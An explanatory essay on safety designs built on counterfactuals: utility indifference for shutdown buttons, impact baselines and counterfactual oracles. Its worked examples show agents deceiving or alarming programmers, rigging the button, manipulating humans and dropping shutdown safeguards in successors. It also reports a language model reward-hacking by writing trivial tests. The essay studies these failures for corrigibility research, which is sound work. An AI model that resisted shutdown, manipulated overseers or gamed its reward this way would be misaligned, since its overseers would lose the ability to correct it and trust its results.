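# Safety proposals that depend on counterfactuals: utility indifference, impact baselines and counterfactual oracles

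## What it means to build safety on a counterfactual

Some proposals for safe AI tie a system's reward, or the answer it gives, to a world other than the actual one. In that world nobody pressed the shutdown button, or the system never acted, or nobody read its answer. A counterfactual is a statement or calculation about what would happen in a world that differs from the actual one in a stated way. Courts use counterfactuals to assign blame, and doctors use them to judge treatments. It is less familiar to build a counterfactual into the process that determines what a system does, as these proposals do.

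Three families of safety design rely on counterfactuals. Utility indifference, the best-known shutdown-button design, gives an agent that is switched off the reward it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, so it gains nothing by preventing or provoking the press. Impact measures subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when the world differs from a comparison world, often one in which the agent did nothing. Counterfactual oracles are question-answering systems that receive a score only in the rare episodes when nobody reads the answer, so they gain nothing by giving answers that sway readers.

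Building safety on a counterfactual is appealing because it removes the bad incentive itself. A designer might fear, for example, that an oracle will manipulate the people who read its answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) diagrams a counterfactual oracle using two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they do not. The reward depends only on the copy in which the answer goes unread. Nothing the answer does to real readers can raise the reward, so the designer doesn't have to anticipate every form of manipulation, as they would if they wrote rules against it.

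Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, treats stop buttons and oracles as designs built by the same method. The designers give the agent a deliberately wrong model of the world, and the agent finds the action that would do best in that model, then performs it in the real world. Safety therefore depends heavily on the false model. If it is false in some way the designers did not intend, the agent will competently optimise for the wrong thing.

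### Two ways to suppose that nobody pressed the button

Most of these designs assume an agent that maximises expected utility. Each possible outcome has a number called its utility, and an action's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome given that action. The agent's policy is the rule that maps everything it has observed and done so far to its next action, or to a probability for each possible action.

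The difficulty is in the word "given", because there are two ways of supposing that something is so.

Conditioning on an event means learning that it occurred and updating the probabilities of everything connected with it, including its possible causes. Intervention needs a causal model. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, such a model consists of variables and equations, where each equation computes one variable from its direct causes. Intervening on a variable X means replacing its equation with X = x and leaving the other equations unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, writes the operation as do(X = x). It may change the effects of X, but it leaves beliefs about the causes of X unchanged.

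A numerical example shows the difference. A machine develops a fault on one shift in five. A guard watches the machine and can press a button to stop it. The guard presses the button with probability 0.9 if there is a fault, and by mistake with probability 0.05 if there is none. How likely is a fault on a shift when the button stays unpressed?

That depends on why it stays unpressed. Suppose the guard was free to press and did not. The button stays unpressed on shifts with a fault that the guard missed, and on shifts with no fault and no false alarm:

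P(no press) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.02 + 0.76 = 0.78

P(fault | no press) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 0.026

The guard's inaction is good evidence that the machine is sound, and the chance of a fault falls from 20% to about 2.6%. Now suppose that somebody jammed the button before the shift, without looking at the machine. The guard's inaction no longer carries any information:

P(fault | do(no press)) = P(fault) = 0.2

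A third question, with a third answer, is what the shift would have been like if the guard, who did press the button, had not pressed it. Pearl calls questions of this kind counterfactuals in a stricter sense of the word, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a three-step procedure for answering them. The first step is to update on what actually happened. A press occurs with probability 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22, and a fault accounts for 0.18 of that, so the chance of a fault given a press is about 82%. The second step is to replace the button's equation with "no press", and the third is to recompute everything downstream of the button. The fault is upstream, so the imagined shift without a press still has about an 82% chance of a fault.

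The phrase "the world in which nobody pressed the button" can therefore mean a world with a fault rate of 2.6%, 20% or 82%, and a designer who writes it into a specification has not yet chosen which.

The choice between conditioning and intervention can change what an agent does. Suppose an agent must decide at the start of the shift whether to run the machine fast or slowly. A fast run is worth 10 without a fault and −40 with one. A slow run is worth 4 either way. The designers want the agent to plan as though nobody will press the button. If they implement this by conditioning, a fast run has an expected utility of about 0.974 × 10 − 0.026 × 40, or 8.7, so the agent runs the machine fast. If they implement it by intervention, the expected utility of a fast run is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, so the agent runs it slowly.

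Conditioning is appropriate for an agent that has watched a whole shift go by without a press, because it has real evidence and should use 2.6%. But at the start of the shift this agent has watched nothing, so it runs the machine fast based on evidence it does not have. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains that the two calculations give different answers when the variable in question and the outcome share a cause that nobody has controlled for. Here that cause is the fault, which leads the guard to press the button and also ruins the fast run.

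Philosophers have argued for decades over a version of this choice. They disagree about whether an agent weighing its own actions should condition on the action, as in evidential decision theory, or intervene on it, as in causal decision theory.

### Where a design gets its other world

A designer can obtain the counterfactual from conditioning, from intervention, from simulation or from a lottery. They demand different things of the designer.

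Conditioning is the least demanding method, since it needs only a set of probabilities and no knowledge of what causes what. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses it to analyze utility indifference, where the credit for a shutdown includes the utility that the agent expects given that the button isn't pressed. The drawback, as the guard example shows, is that supposing an event also changes beliefs about its causes. Conditioning is also undefined for an event of probability zero, because the probability of the supposed event is the denominator of the conditional probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early description of a purely predictive system called the Scientist AI, warns about this problem, noting that any answer can look valid if a hypothetical scenario contradicts the training data outright.

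Intervention avoids the shift in beliefs about causes, but it requires a correct causal graph, whether a person specifies it or a learning process finds it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a later version of the Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, that uses intervention. Its predictor must learn to answer questions of the form "what is the probability of y if the deployed prediction is set to q?", where the do operator fixes the prediction. The consequences of a deployed prediction send no training signal back into the same training run.

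A designer can also pick a default policy, a fixed course of behaviour such as doing nothing, and compute what would have happened under it. This requires a world model good enough to run forward from the start. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines one such calculation. The agent uses everything it has observed so far to work out which state it probably started in, and the calculation then runs the default policy from that state. This resembles the three-step procedure from the guard example, but with a whole policy in place of a single button. Many impact measures use a similar calculation to get their comparison world, in which the agent does nothing.

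The remaining option is to make the alternative world real occasionally, at random. The machine's owner could roll a hundred-sided die before each shift, disconnect the button whenever it lands on 1, and count the faults on those shifts. Over enough of them the fault rate would approach 20%, because the roll is independent of the machine. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) builds its oracle on this principle. A random event occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everybody, and an automatic system scores the answer only when that happens.

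Although the oracle's best answer is formally a conditional expectation, the complaint about the fast-running agent does not apply to it, provided that the draw really is random. A random draw has no causes in common with the outcome, so learning that it came up gives no information about the rest of the world, and conditioning on it gives the same number as intervening. Randomised drug trials rely on the same fact.

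The lottery removes the need for an accurate causal model, but it wastes some episodes. It also shows only what happens when the button is dead unpredictably. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make this point about agents that try actions at random to learn their effects. The same action may have other consequences when it is a settled and known habit. Operators who do not know that the button is dead today will behave as they always do, but they might service the machine more often if they knew it was always dead.

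### Three ways to get it wrong

A counterfactual is mis-specified if the alternative world it describes is not the one the designers meant, if someone has estimated that world wrongly, or if the agent can alter it. These faults need different remedies.

Choosing the wrong counterfactual world is an error of definition, which the agent cannot correct with more data or intelligence. The agent that uses 2.6% at the start of the shift calculates correctly but answers a question its designers did not mean to ask. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from impact measures. If the comparison world is the state in which the agent started, a customer who eats a plate of sushi changes the world irreversibly, so the agent has a reason to take the plate away.

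Even with the right definition, the estimate can be wrong. Suppose the owner of the machine wants the 20% figure, but every record comes from a shift on which the guard did not press the button. Faults will appear on 2.6% of the recorded shifts, and more records of the same kind will only make the owner more confident in the 2.6% figure.

Better experiments would fix that case but not every case, because only one outcome ever occurs for any one person or episode, and the other has to come from assumptions. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) restates the general result that neither observation nor experiment is enough, in general, to settle what would have happened in a particular episode. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of how much this can leave open. Ted was exposed to asbestos and has lung cancer. In a population like his, 11% of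 people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, against 6% of people not exposed. Those rates don't settle whether Ted would have escaped lung cancer without the asbestos.

If the two groups are otherwise alike, 6 in every 100 exposed people would have fallen ill anyway. If those 6 are all among the 11 who did fall ill, the asbestos caused the other 5 cases, and the chance that Ted would have stayed well without it is 5/11, about 45%. But the 6 might all be people who stayed well because the asbestos somehow protected them, and then the chance is 100%. The two percentages are consistent with any chance from about 45% to 100%. A safety design that needs a counterfactual about a single episode has the same uncertainty, unless its designers know the mechanism as well as the statistics.

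In indifference designs, a mismatch between the designers' estimate and the agent's can matter more than an error in either. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that designers must use the agent's model of the world for their calculations when it differs from the true one. Suppose the designers correctly estimate that carrying on is worth 5 units of utility, and give the agent 5 units for a shutdown. If the agent expects 8 from carrying on, a shutdown would lose it 3 units by its own estimate, so it has a reason to prevent one.

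An agent that can influence its own counterfactual is the most troubling case, because greater competence makes the problem worse. The earlier agent that conditions on "no press" could install a sensor that presses the button when, and only when, a fault occurs. The machine would still be faulty one shift in five, but P(fault | no press) would drop to zero, and the agent's estimate of the value of a fast run would rise from 8.7 to 10. The agent therefore has a reason to install the sensor even if it does nothing for the machine. The philosopher David Lewis called this "managing the news", which means acting to change what one will learn as if that changed the underlying facts. Soares and colleagues found that a utility-indifferent agent can have this motive, and suggested that replacing conditioning with counterfactual reasoning might remove it.

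Under intervention, the agent gains nothing from the sensor, because do(no press) cuts the link from fault to button, however strong the agent has made that link. Other designs need a separate guarantee that the agent cannot tamper with the event its reward depends on. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if the agent's policy can change its probability, and unriggable otherwise.

### Logical counterfactuals

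In all these cases the supposition is at least coherent, since a button could have stayed unpressed. A logical counterfactual states what would follow if a fixed computation, such as the agent's own program, had a different output. If the program is deterministic and returns "slow", then "it returns fast" is a contradiction, like supposing that 7 is even. Conditioning on it means dividing by its probability, which is zero. Intervening on one machine's physical action leaves every other machine running the same program unchanged, even though identical programs cannot give different outputs. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, concluded that no satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals existed, and they regarded the gap as an obstacle to alignment. They argued that tests cannot cover every situation a very capable system will meet, so confidence in it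 has to rest on understanding why its decisions are good. A good decision is one that beats the alternatives, and for a deterministic agent each alternative is something its program does not output. They also did not expect an intelligent system to repair a defect in its decision theory by itself, because an agent that evaluates alternatives by causal intervention would, by its own calculation, resist some of the corrections.

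## Utility indifference and the shutdown button

An agent that maximises expected utility has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whatever its goal, because it can usually achieve more of that goal by staying on. Utility indifference is meant to remove that reason.

In the first version of the idea, in *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy it at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before defecting. But if it did not care whether the explosives went off, it would probably defect without disarming them, since a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail. The obvious way to make the AI indifferent is to make an explosion worth exactly as much to it as a successful defection, but this requires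 the designers to know what counts as defection and how much the AI values it. If they knew that, they could make defection worthless instead.

Armstrong's rule needs neither piece of knowledge. The designers choose an event X with two possible results, such as a quantum measurement, and arrange for the result X = 1 to set off the explosives. They group the possible worlds in which X takes place by their history up to that moment. Suppose in one group the AI's average utility is 50 if X = 0 and 0 if X = 1. The rule adds 50 to the utility of every X = 1 world in that group, so both results have the same average. The AI then makes the same decisions before the measurement whatever the probability of X = 1, and the designers can set that probability close to 1.

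Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to a coin toss because its probability stays constant. The outcome also never becomes certain in advance, so the AI never has to average over worlds it knows to be impossible. He expected an AI that could rewrite itself to keep the adjustment, but warned that nothing guarantees this.

### A fixed reward for shutting down

Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as one of the four authors, replaced the explosives with a shutdown button and the measurement with a human decision. Their model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which, perhaps along with other things. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which is a first attempt at stating their goals and may be flawed, and another, U_S,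 that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single utility function U that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build successors and subagents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

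The model takes U_S as given, although the authors admit it would be hard to write. For example, an AI halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it immediately let go of the heavy machinery.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent's task is worth 10 and the agent expects a press with probability 0.5. It could cut that probability to 0.1 by deceiving the programmers, but the effort would reduce the value of the task to 9.

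Honest: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c

Deceptive: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c

Deception pays whenever c is below 7.75. The agent could also spend the same effort on alarming the programmers, which would raise the probability of a press to 0.9:

Alarming: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c = 0.9 + 0.9c

This beats honesty whenever c is above 10.25. The paper's first two theorems show that such thresholds exist in general. If an otherwise worse action makes a press less likely, a low enough reward makes the action worthwhile, and if it makes a press more likely, a high enough reward does.

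The authors consider the second failure potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get people to press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), however, drops the complete ban on causing shutdown, since it may be desirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

A reward of exactly 10 avoids both failures in this example, but there is little room for error. If deceiving or alarming the programmers reduced the agent's utility by only 0.1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. The right value also changes as the agent works. If the agent wins a lottery, it can achieve much more by carrying on, so the old reward becomes too low and the agent has a reason to resist shutdown. After a serious loss, the same reward is too high, and the agent has a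 reason to press its own shutdown button.

### The correction term

Soares and colleagues therefore let the reward vary with the agent's prospects. If nobody presses the button, U equals U_N. If somebody does, U equals U_S + f(a1), where f(a1) is a correction term that depends on the agent's first action. They choose it so that the agent expects the same utility in both cases:

E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_S + f(a1) | press; a1]

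Here E stands for expected value, the words after the bar give the event on which the agent conditions, and a1 is the action it has taken. Since f(a1) is a fixed number once the agent has chosen a1, it can come out of the expectation:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

The first part adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on, so the agent has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to get the button pressed.

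The term f(a1) is the same for every second action, so it cannot affect which one the agent prefers. After a press, the agent takes the action that maximizes U_S, which is to shut down. The definition is therefore not circular, even though f depends on what the agent expects after a press, which depends on the action it will choose using U, and U contains f.

Before the press, the expected utility of a first action is

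E[U; a1] = P(no press; a1) × E[U_N | no press; a1] + P(press; a1) × (E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1))

Substituting the definition of f turns the final bracket into E[U_N | no press; a1]. The two probabilities sum to 1, which leaves

E[U; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1]

The agent's expected utility no longer depends on the probability that someone presses the button. In the earlier example, honesty is now worth 10, while deceiving and alarming the programmers are worth 9 each. Honesty would still be the best option if each of the other two reduced utility by only a thousandth of a unit. Until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will.

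### The coin and the arm

That would be harmless if the button were unrelated to anything else the agent cares about. Soares and colleagues test the design on an agent that is about to watch a fair coin toss. U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can either just watch or build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If it watches, an unpressed button says nothing about the coin:

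E[U; watch] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so P(heads | no press; arm) = 1:

E[U; arm] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and the agent then shuts down. But the correction term raises its utility to 10, the average over the worlds in which the button stays unpressed. That average includes only heads worlds, because the arm ensures that the button is pressed whenever the coin lands tails.

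A tiny arm does little damage. But if building it used up resources worth 4 units of U_N, the agent would still calculate its value as 10 − 4 = 6, which is more than 5. The agent would actually get 6 after heads and −4 after tails, an average of 1.

The behaviour is stranger at longer odds. If the coin is replaced with a gamble that pays 10 once in a thousand times and otherwise nothing, and the alternative is a safe job worth 9, an ordinary U_N-maximiser values the gamble at 0.01 and takes the job. The indifferent agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the gamble fails. The button then stays unpressed only if the gamble wins, so the agent values the gamble at 10 and turns down the job, even though it will shut down 999 times in a thousand.

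The agent can also have a motive to prevent the button from being pressed. If somebody has already installed an arm that presses the button on heads, leaving it there is worth 0 and removing it is worth 5, so the agent removes it. Both motives can also arise when people press the button. An agent without access to its button could commit itself to destructive behaviour after every disappointment, so that the programmers press the button for it. And if the programmers would press the button on seeing an outcome that scores very highly under U_N, the agent has a reason to change the programmers so that they don't. This case is particularly bad because the button is meant to let people stop outcomes that score highly under U_N but that they don't want.

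As with the sensor that pressed the button on every fault, conditioning on "no press" leads the agent to manage the news. Under intervention, P(heads | do(no press)) is 0.5 with or without the arm, so both actions are worth 5. Soares and colleagues noted the resemblance to evidential decision theory but left a counterfactual fix to later work. Some later designs compute the compensation from a default policy, including Armstrong and O'Rourke's 2017 design, which Holtman considers correct. Others use the do operator.

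Removing the correction term while keeping the conditioning does not help. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes an agent that gives fixed weights to the two cases, for example 0.75 to U_N given no press and 0.25 to the shutdown utility given a press. If an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, this agent seizes the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits, so that the Earth is safe in every world where the button is not pressed.

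Armstrong's original rule would pass the coin test because it compares only worlds with the same history up to the measurement. If an arm started the measurement after tails, the compensation would be the value of carrying on after tails, which is 0, so the arm would be worth no more than watching. The 2015 design instead averages over everything the agent might observe alongside an unpressed button, including the coin landing the other way.

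### Why the agent will not pay for obedient successors

The requirement about successors fails for a different reason. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is starting a construction project and must write the software for the heavy machinery. It could write software that brings the machines to a safe halt when somebody presses the button, but this would take slightly more time. Suppose U_N is 10 for the project without this feature and 9.99 with it, while U_S is −1,000 for a shutdown if the machines keep running and 0 if they stop.

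Without the feature, f = 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so a shutdown is worth −1,000 + 1,010 = 10.

With the feature, f = 9.99 − 0 = 9.99, so a shutdown is worth 0 + 9.99 = 9.99.

The agent leaves the feature out even if it is almost certain that somebody will press the button, because the compensation grows by exactly as much as the damage. By Theorem 6 of the paper, the agent prefers the action with the higher value under U_N, however small the advantage and however bad the result under U_S. For the same reason, it has no incentive to delete the shutdown behaviour from its own code, but will do so for the slightest gain in convenience.

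Arbital traces the problem to the minus sign in the correction term, and generally advises "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." Setting the compensation in advance does not solve the problem, because the agent would then disapprove of later versions of itself that used a different amount.

The paper predicts that this fault will be harder to repair than the one with the arm, and the algebra supports that prediction. If we replace both conditional expectations in f with interventions, the expected value of U_S after a press still cancels out. This cancellation makes the agent indifferent, so a design that keeps it cannot also make the agent care how well a shutdown goes.

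The requirements also conflict. A true U_N-maximiser that expected no press would not use any resources to give its machines stop buttons, so an agent that behaves exactly like one will not either. Somebody has to decide how much U_N the agent should give up to keep its successors obedient. That amount needs a limit, because otherwise the agent could use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. More recent papers differ on how many of the requirements a design can meet. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a design that meets the other four, with an extension for successors. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single numerical reward can meet all five across a broad class of decision problems, and instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority.

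### What else an indifferent agent lacks

Utility indifference can remove an agent's reason to resist its shutdown button and still leave people without control of the agent. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) point out that an indifferent agent need not maintain equipment that matters only during a shutdown, or make sure that the instruction it receives is the right one. It may also build subagents that ignore instructions.

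To specify what is missing, they define a standard called shutdown instructability, which has three parts. The agent shuts down whenever the human asks. It ensures that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse in expectation. It is also cautious, so that shutting it down does no harm in expectation. This last part is meant to stop an agent from making itself indispensable.

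They then prove that utility indifference meets a weaker version of this standard, in which the agent must obey only the requests that actually arise, if four conditions hold. First, every first action that is best assuming the button is not pressed must leave the human vigilant. Second, every such action must leave the agent, including any subagents, able to shut down. Third, each instruction must have a probability above zero. Fourth, shutdown must be harmless whatever the agent has done. The first two conditions already include most of what a designer would want the method to ensure.

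One of Carey and Everitt's examples shows what happens when the vigilance condition fails. A human wants the AI to shut down half of the time and, if left alone, will ask for shutdown in exactly those cases. The AI can manipulate the human, who may then fail to ask, and doing so earns it a little extra reward whether or not the button is pressed. The indifferent AI manipulates the human and then obeys whatever request it gets. The human's expected utility is −1/4, worse than if the AI had shut down. Indifference removed the AI's motive to manipulate the human for the sake of the button, but the extra reward was still a motive, and the AI placed no value on an honest request. Similarly, a chatbot that flatters its users to keep them talking could silence their objections as a by-product. Carey and Everitt show that a design based on intervention fails on the same example.

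### Bets about the button

An agent that acts as if nobody will press its shutdown button should be willing to bet at any odds that nobody will. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, describes an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible a year from now. Someone offers it a bet in a sealed container, to be opened after 364 days, so that the bet cannot affect whether anyone presses the button. The agent gains one paperclip if the button stays unpressed and loses a million if somebody presses it. Because the agent evaluates the bet as if nobody will press the button, it expects to gain one paperclip and accepts, even if a press is very likely.

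This fault is separate from managing the news, since the bet does not affect the button, and replacing conditioning with do(no press) would leave the bet's value at +1. Audere's proof implies that some fault of this kind is unavoidable, because two conditions that seem reasonable cannot both hold. Under the betting condition, if two actions make an event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility. Under the indifference condition, the agent prefers one action to another if it is better both given that the event occurs and given that it does not, regardless of how the two actions affect the event's probability.

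The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland. The agent can bet on either country, and a winning bet pays 1. It has to send the bet by courier to one of the countries. The courier is an eloquent pacifist who is likely to talk his host into surrendering, so whichever country he visits has only a 0.1 probability of winning. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against his host.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
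|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier is going to Northland, the betting condition requires the agent to bet on Southland, since 0.8 is more than 0.1. But sending that bet to Southland would save the fee whoever wins, so the indifference condition requires the agent to prefer that. If the courier is going to Southland, the betting condition favours a bet on Northland, and the indifference condition then favours sending that bet to Northland. The agent has returned to where it started, even though it preferred each option to the one before. Audere shows that a similar cycle exists for any utility function that does not rate all outcomes equally.

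One reader translated the story into the shutdown problem. A Northland victory stands for no shutdown, and sending the courier there stands for behaving in a way that looks dangerous. A bet on Southland stands for doing only work that people can interrupt without loss. An ordinary utility maximiser might then choose such work and act alarmingly to make sure people interrupt it.

The proof is valid, but it is debatable whether a safe agent should satisfy both conditions. A commenter suggested letting the agent choose between the two options worth 0.8 by tossing a coin, which would leave the war evenly balanced. That adds a fifth option, but the preferences among the original four still form a cycle. Another objection is that the betting condition requires the wrong behavior. Suppose an AI can raise human intelligence either through careful trials or by releasing a virus that also makes people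 love the AI and never want to shut it down. Both plans make a press very unlikely, and the virus works sooner, so the betting condition requires the AI to release it. The condition depends on the probabilities of a press but not the reasons for them, and the commenter concluded that a good solution would need something like counterfactuals.

The virus is a good reason not to insist on the betting condition everywhere. But dropping it altogether also causes problems, as Audere pointed out to a commenter whose alternative design would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody would press the button. Better counterfactuals would not remove the conflict either. In the war story, the payoffs depend only on the bet, the fee and the winner, so intervening to make Northland win gives the same numbers as conditioning on its victory. Audere concludes that designers should look for agents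 that break one of the conditions in limited and predictable ways.

### A restatement in 2025, and a reply

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employed three of the 2015 paper's four authors, still treats the problem as unsolved. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 post, reproduces the institute's account from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In this account, a button switches an AI from one utility function, U1, to another, U2. Rescaling the two so that the AI expects equal utility from each works only for a moment, because the AI will want to press the button after its next setback. According to the post, the next idea people propose amounts to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. Such an AI has a reason to terrify its user into pressing the button after every setback. Since it believes the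 button can't be pressed, it would then also believe that the setbacks can't happen. The institute held workshops on the problem, but none of the mathematicians who attended found a really good solution. MIRI cites this experience as one reason it is confident that alignment is hard.

A commenter on the post disagreed, saying that Armstrong's indifference method fully solves the narrow problem of switching between U1 and U2 when combined with a known change that stops the agent managing the news. In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If Alice presses a button, his destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral, and a device adjusts his pay to keep his expected reward the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral when she presses it, he gets an extra £10.

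The device accounts for Bob's location and the traffic when Alice presses the button. A traffic jam is therefore equally bad for him whether or not she presses it, and he gains nothing by making jams coincide with presses. The commenter is right about the narrow problem, and the example avoids the fault the post describes. But the commenter also notes that Bob will not give up even one minute to take a route that passes close to both places. The institute's version of the problem requires an AI to put the same button on any robots it builds, and an AI that reasons like Bob would not give up anything to do so.

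Other commenters questioned how much the failures prove. One pointed out that the 2015 paper considers only agents that maximise expected utility, and argued that the case for this restriction is weak. Another said that supporting the institute's confidence would take something like twenty papers, each relaxing the assumptions in a different way and mapping how to escape the resulting impossibility theorems. Defenders replied that expected utility is the best available theory of rational agents. Critics answered that it describes people, animals and language models badly, and that having no better theory is a poor reason to trust its predictions about future AI.

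## Rewards defined by what a default policy would have done

The 2015 shutdown design goes wrong because the agent can influence which worlds have an unpressed button. Designers can avoid this by choosing a default policy and making the reward depend on what would have happened under it. Armstrong and O'Rourke present this method alongside several related ones and apply them all to one example, a robot working at a concert where many customers are too young to drink.

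### The robot at the door

Half of the people who arrive are adults. The robot sees only whether a person looks old enough, and looks are right two times in three. It can give the person a wristband marked "18 and over", refuse to give one, or ask for ID. If it asks, it learns whether the person is an adult but loses 1 unit of reward. If it decides without asking, there is a 1% chance that a human then checks the person's ID. The human corrects any mistake, and the robot loses 1. Later the same robot works at the bar. It earns 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

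Neither job causes trouble by itself. A robot that worked only at the door would give wristbands to people who look mature, since that keeps its penalties lowest, and one that worked only at the bar would serve the people wearing them. But a robot that does both jobs can give people wristbands at the door so that it has more customers to serve at the bar.

If it sorts people honestly, half of them end up with wristbands. It is wrong about one person in three, and a human catches one mistake in a hundred:

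−1/300 + 1/2 = 149/300 ≈ 0.50

If it gives everyone a wristband, a human catches it with a minor one time in 200, and otherwise it sells a drink:

1/200 × (−1) + 199/200 × 1 = 99/100

With these numbers, the designers would have to raise the penalty above 249 before the robot stopped giving wristbands to people who look too young. It would then ask all of them for ID instead. To find that figure, the designers would need to know exactly what a drink is worth to the robot, and indifference methods are intended for rewards that are too complicated for anyone to work that out.

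Language models can learn the same trick through reinforcement learning, which shapes behaviour by trial, error and reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The model was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. It learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on better, held-back tests.

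### Riggable events

The drink reward depends on an event that the robot can rig. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's formal version, an event is a function that assigns a probability to each complete history of observations and actions. The event is unriggable if, at every point in the history, its expected value is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on.

"This customer has a wristband" is riggable because the robot can make it as unlikely as 0.5% by refusing everyone, or as likely as 99.5% by refusing nobody. "This customer is an adult" is unriggable because no policy raises the robot's estimate of it on average. The robot can still learn about a customer's age, and its estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when the customer looks mature.

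*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent that can rig its own goal may choose an action that is worse under every possible goal. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue. Banking is worth 10 if the parent says "banker", and medicine is worth 1 if the parent says "doctor". The mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", so the child picks its goal by picking a parent. Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever goal the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. The paper proves that any riggable process produces a sure loss of this kind under some relabelling of the goals.

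An unriggable event can still allow manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Its chance of getting the reward for a White victory is 1/2 either way, so the event is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because it then earns 1 if its side loses, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

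Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A process for learning a goal is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. The two properties nearly coincide in practice. The Alignment Forum post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains that processes with only the weaker property generally lose it once the agent can gain extra information. For example, if the chess player could see the coin before deciding on the swap, it could choose its goal outright.

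### If the robot always checked ID

The policy counterfactual replaces the riggable event X with a new event Y, "X would have happened if the agent had always followed the default policy". The agent infers the starting state from what it has seen and runs the default from there:

P(Y | history) = Σ P(state | history) × P(X | state, default policy)

The sum is over the possible starting states. The agent's actual actions do not appear in the second factor and affect the first only by providing evidence. Y is therefore unriggable, and in fact uninfluenceable, whichever default the designers choose.

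For the robot, Armstrong and O'Rourke choose the default "always check ID". Every adult would then have a wristband and no minor would, so P(Y) is the probability that the customer is an adult. The reward for serving a drink is P(Y) − (1 − P(Y)) = 2P(Y) − 1, which is +1/3 for a customer who looks mature and −1/3 for one who does not. Whether the customer actually has a wristband no longer affects this reward. The robot therefore sorts people honestly at the door to avoid penalties, and at the bar it serves those it believes to be adults.

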